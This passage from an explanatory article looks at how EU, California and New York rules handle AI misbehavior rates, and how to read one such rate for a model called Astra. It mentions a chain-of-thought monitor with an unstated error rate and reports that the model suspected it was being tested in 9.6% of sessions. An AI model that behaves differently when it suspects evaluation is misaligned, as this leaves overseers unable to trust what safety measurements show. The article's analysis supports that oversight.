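The main laws leave the choice of population to developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It doesn't set a standard population or require a usage-weighted misbehavior rate. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they expect people to use a model and what they assume about that use in their risk assessments. They also agree to supply sample inputs and outputs from their evaluations, which would help officials see what kinds of cases a rate covers. But the full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

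California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't specify the population on which those results should be measured. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so most of the misbehavior counted in system cards falls outside the definition. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply to a developer that used a low misbehavior rate from harmless chats as evidence that a model was safe in dangerous work.

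New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise focuses on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Incident reports give officials a count of failures without the volume of use, and system cards usually give a rate without it. Regulators would need that volume to connect the count to the rate.

### What to look for in a published rate

The table lists the information a reader needs to interpret a misbehavior rate, using Astra's 0.063% as an example. That figure is one of the better-documented ones, but some items are still missing.

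| Item | What OpenAI states for Astra's 0.063% |
|---|---|
| Population | Past Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, with at least one tool call |
| Exclusions | Tasks whose conversation or files OpenAI couldn't recover |
| Dates of the sample | Not stated |
| Weights | Each task counts once |
| System under test | Astra in the real Codex software with its own system prompt, but with simulated tools |
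| Unit of count | The final turn of one task |
| Definition of misbehavior | Severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, with examples |
| Grader | A monitoring model that judges the chain of thought; no error rate stated |
| Count and uncertainty | 34 of 54,218 tasks; no range stated |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | 9.6% of sessions |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, with 73 flags |

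Readers can calculate a rough range from the count, but they can't work out the grader's error rate. The 34 flags could include several false alarms, or the monitor could have missed many more cases than it found. The missing dates matter most to someone using the rate as a forecast, because the work people give agents is changing quickly.
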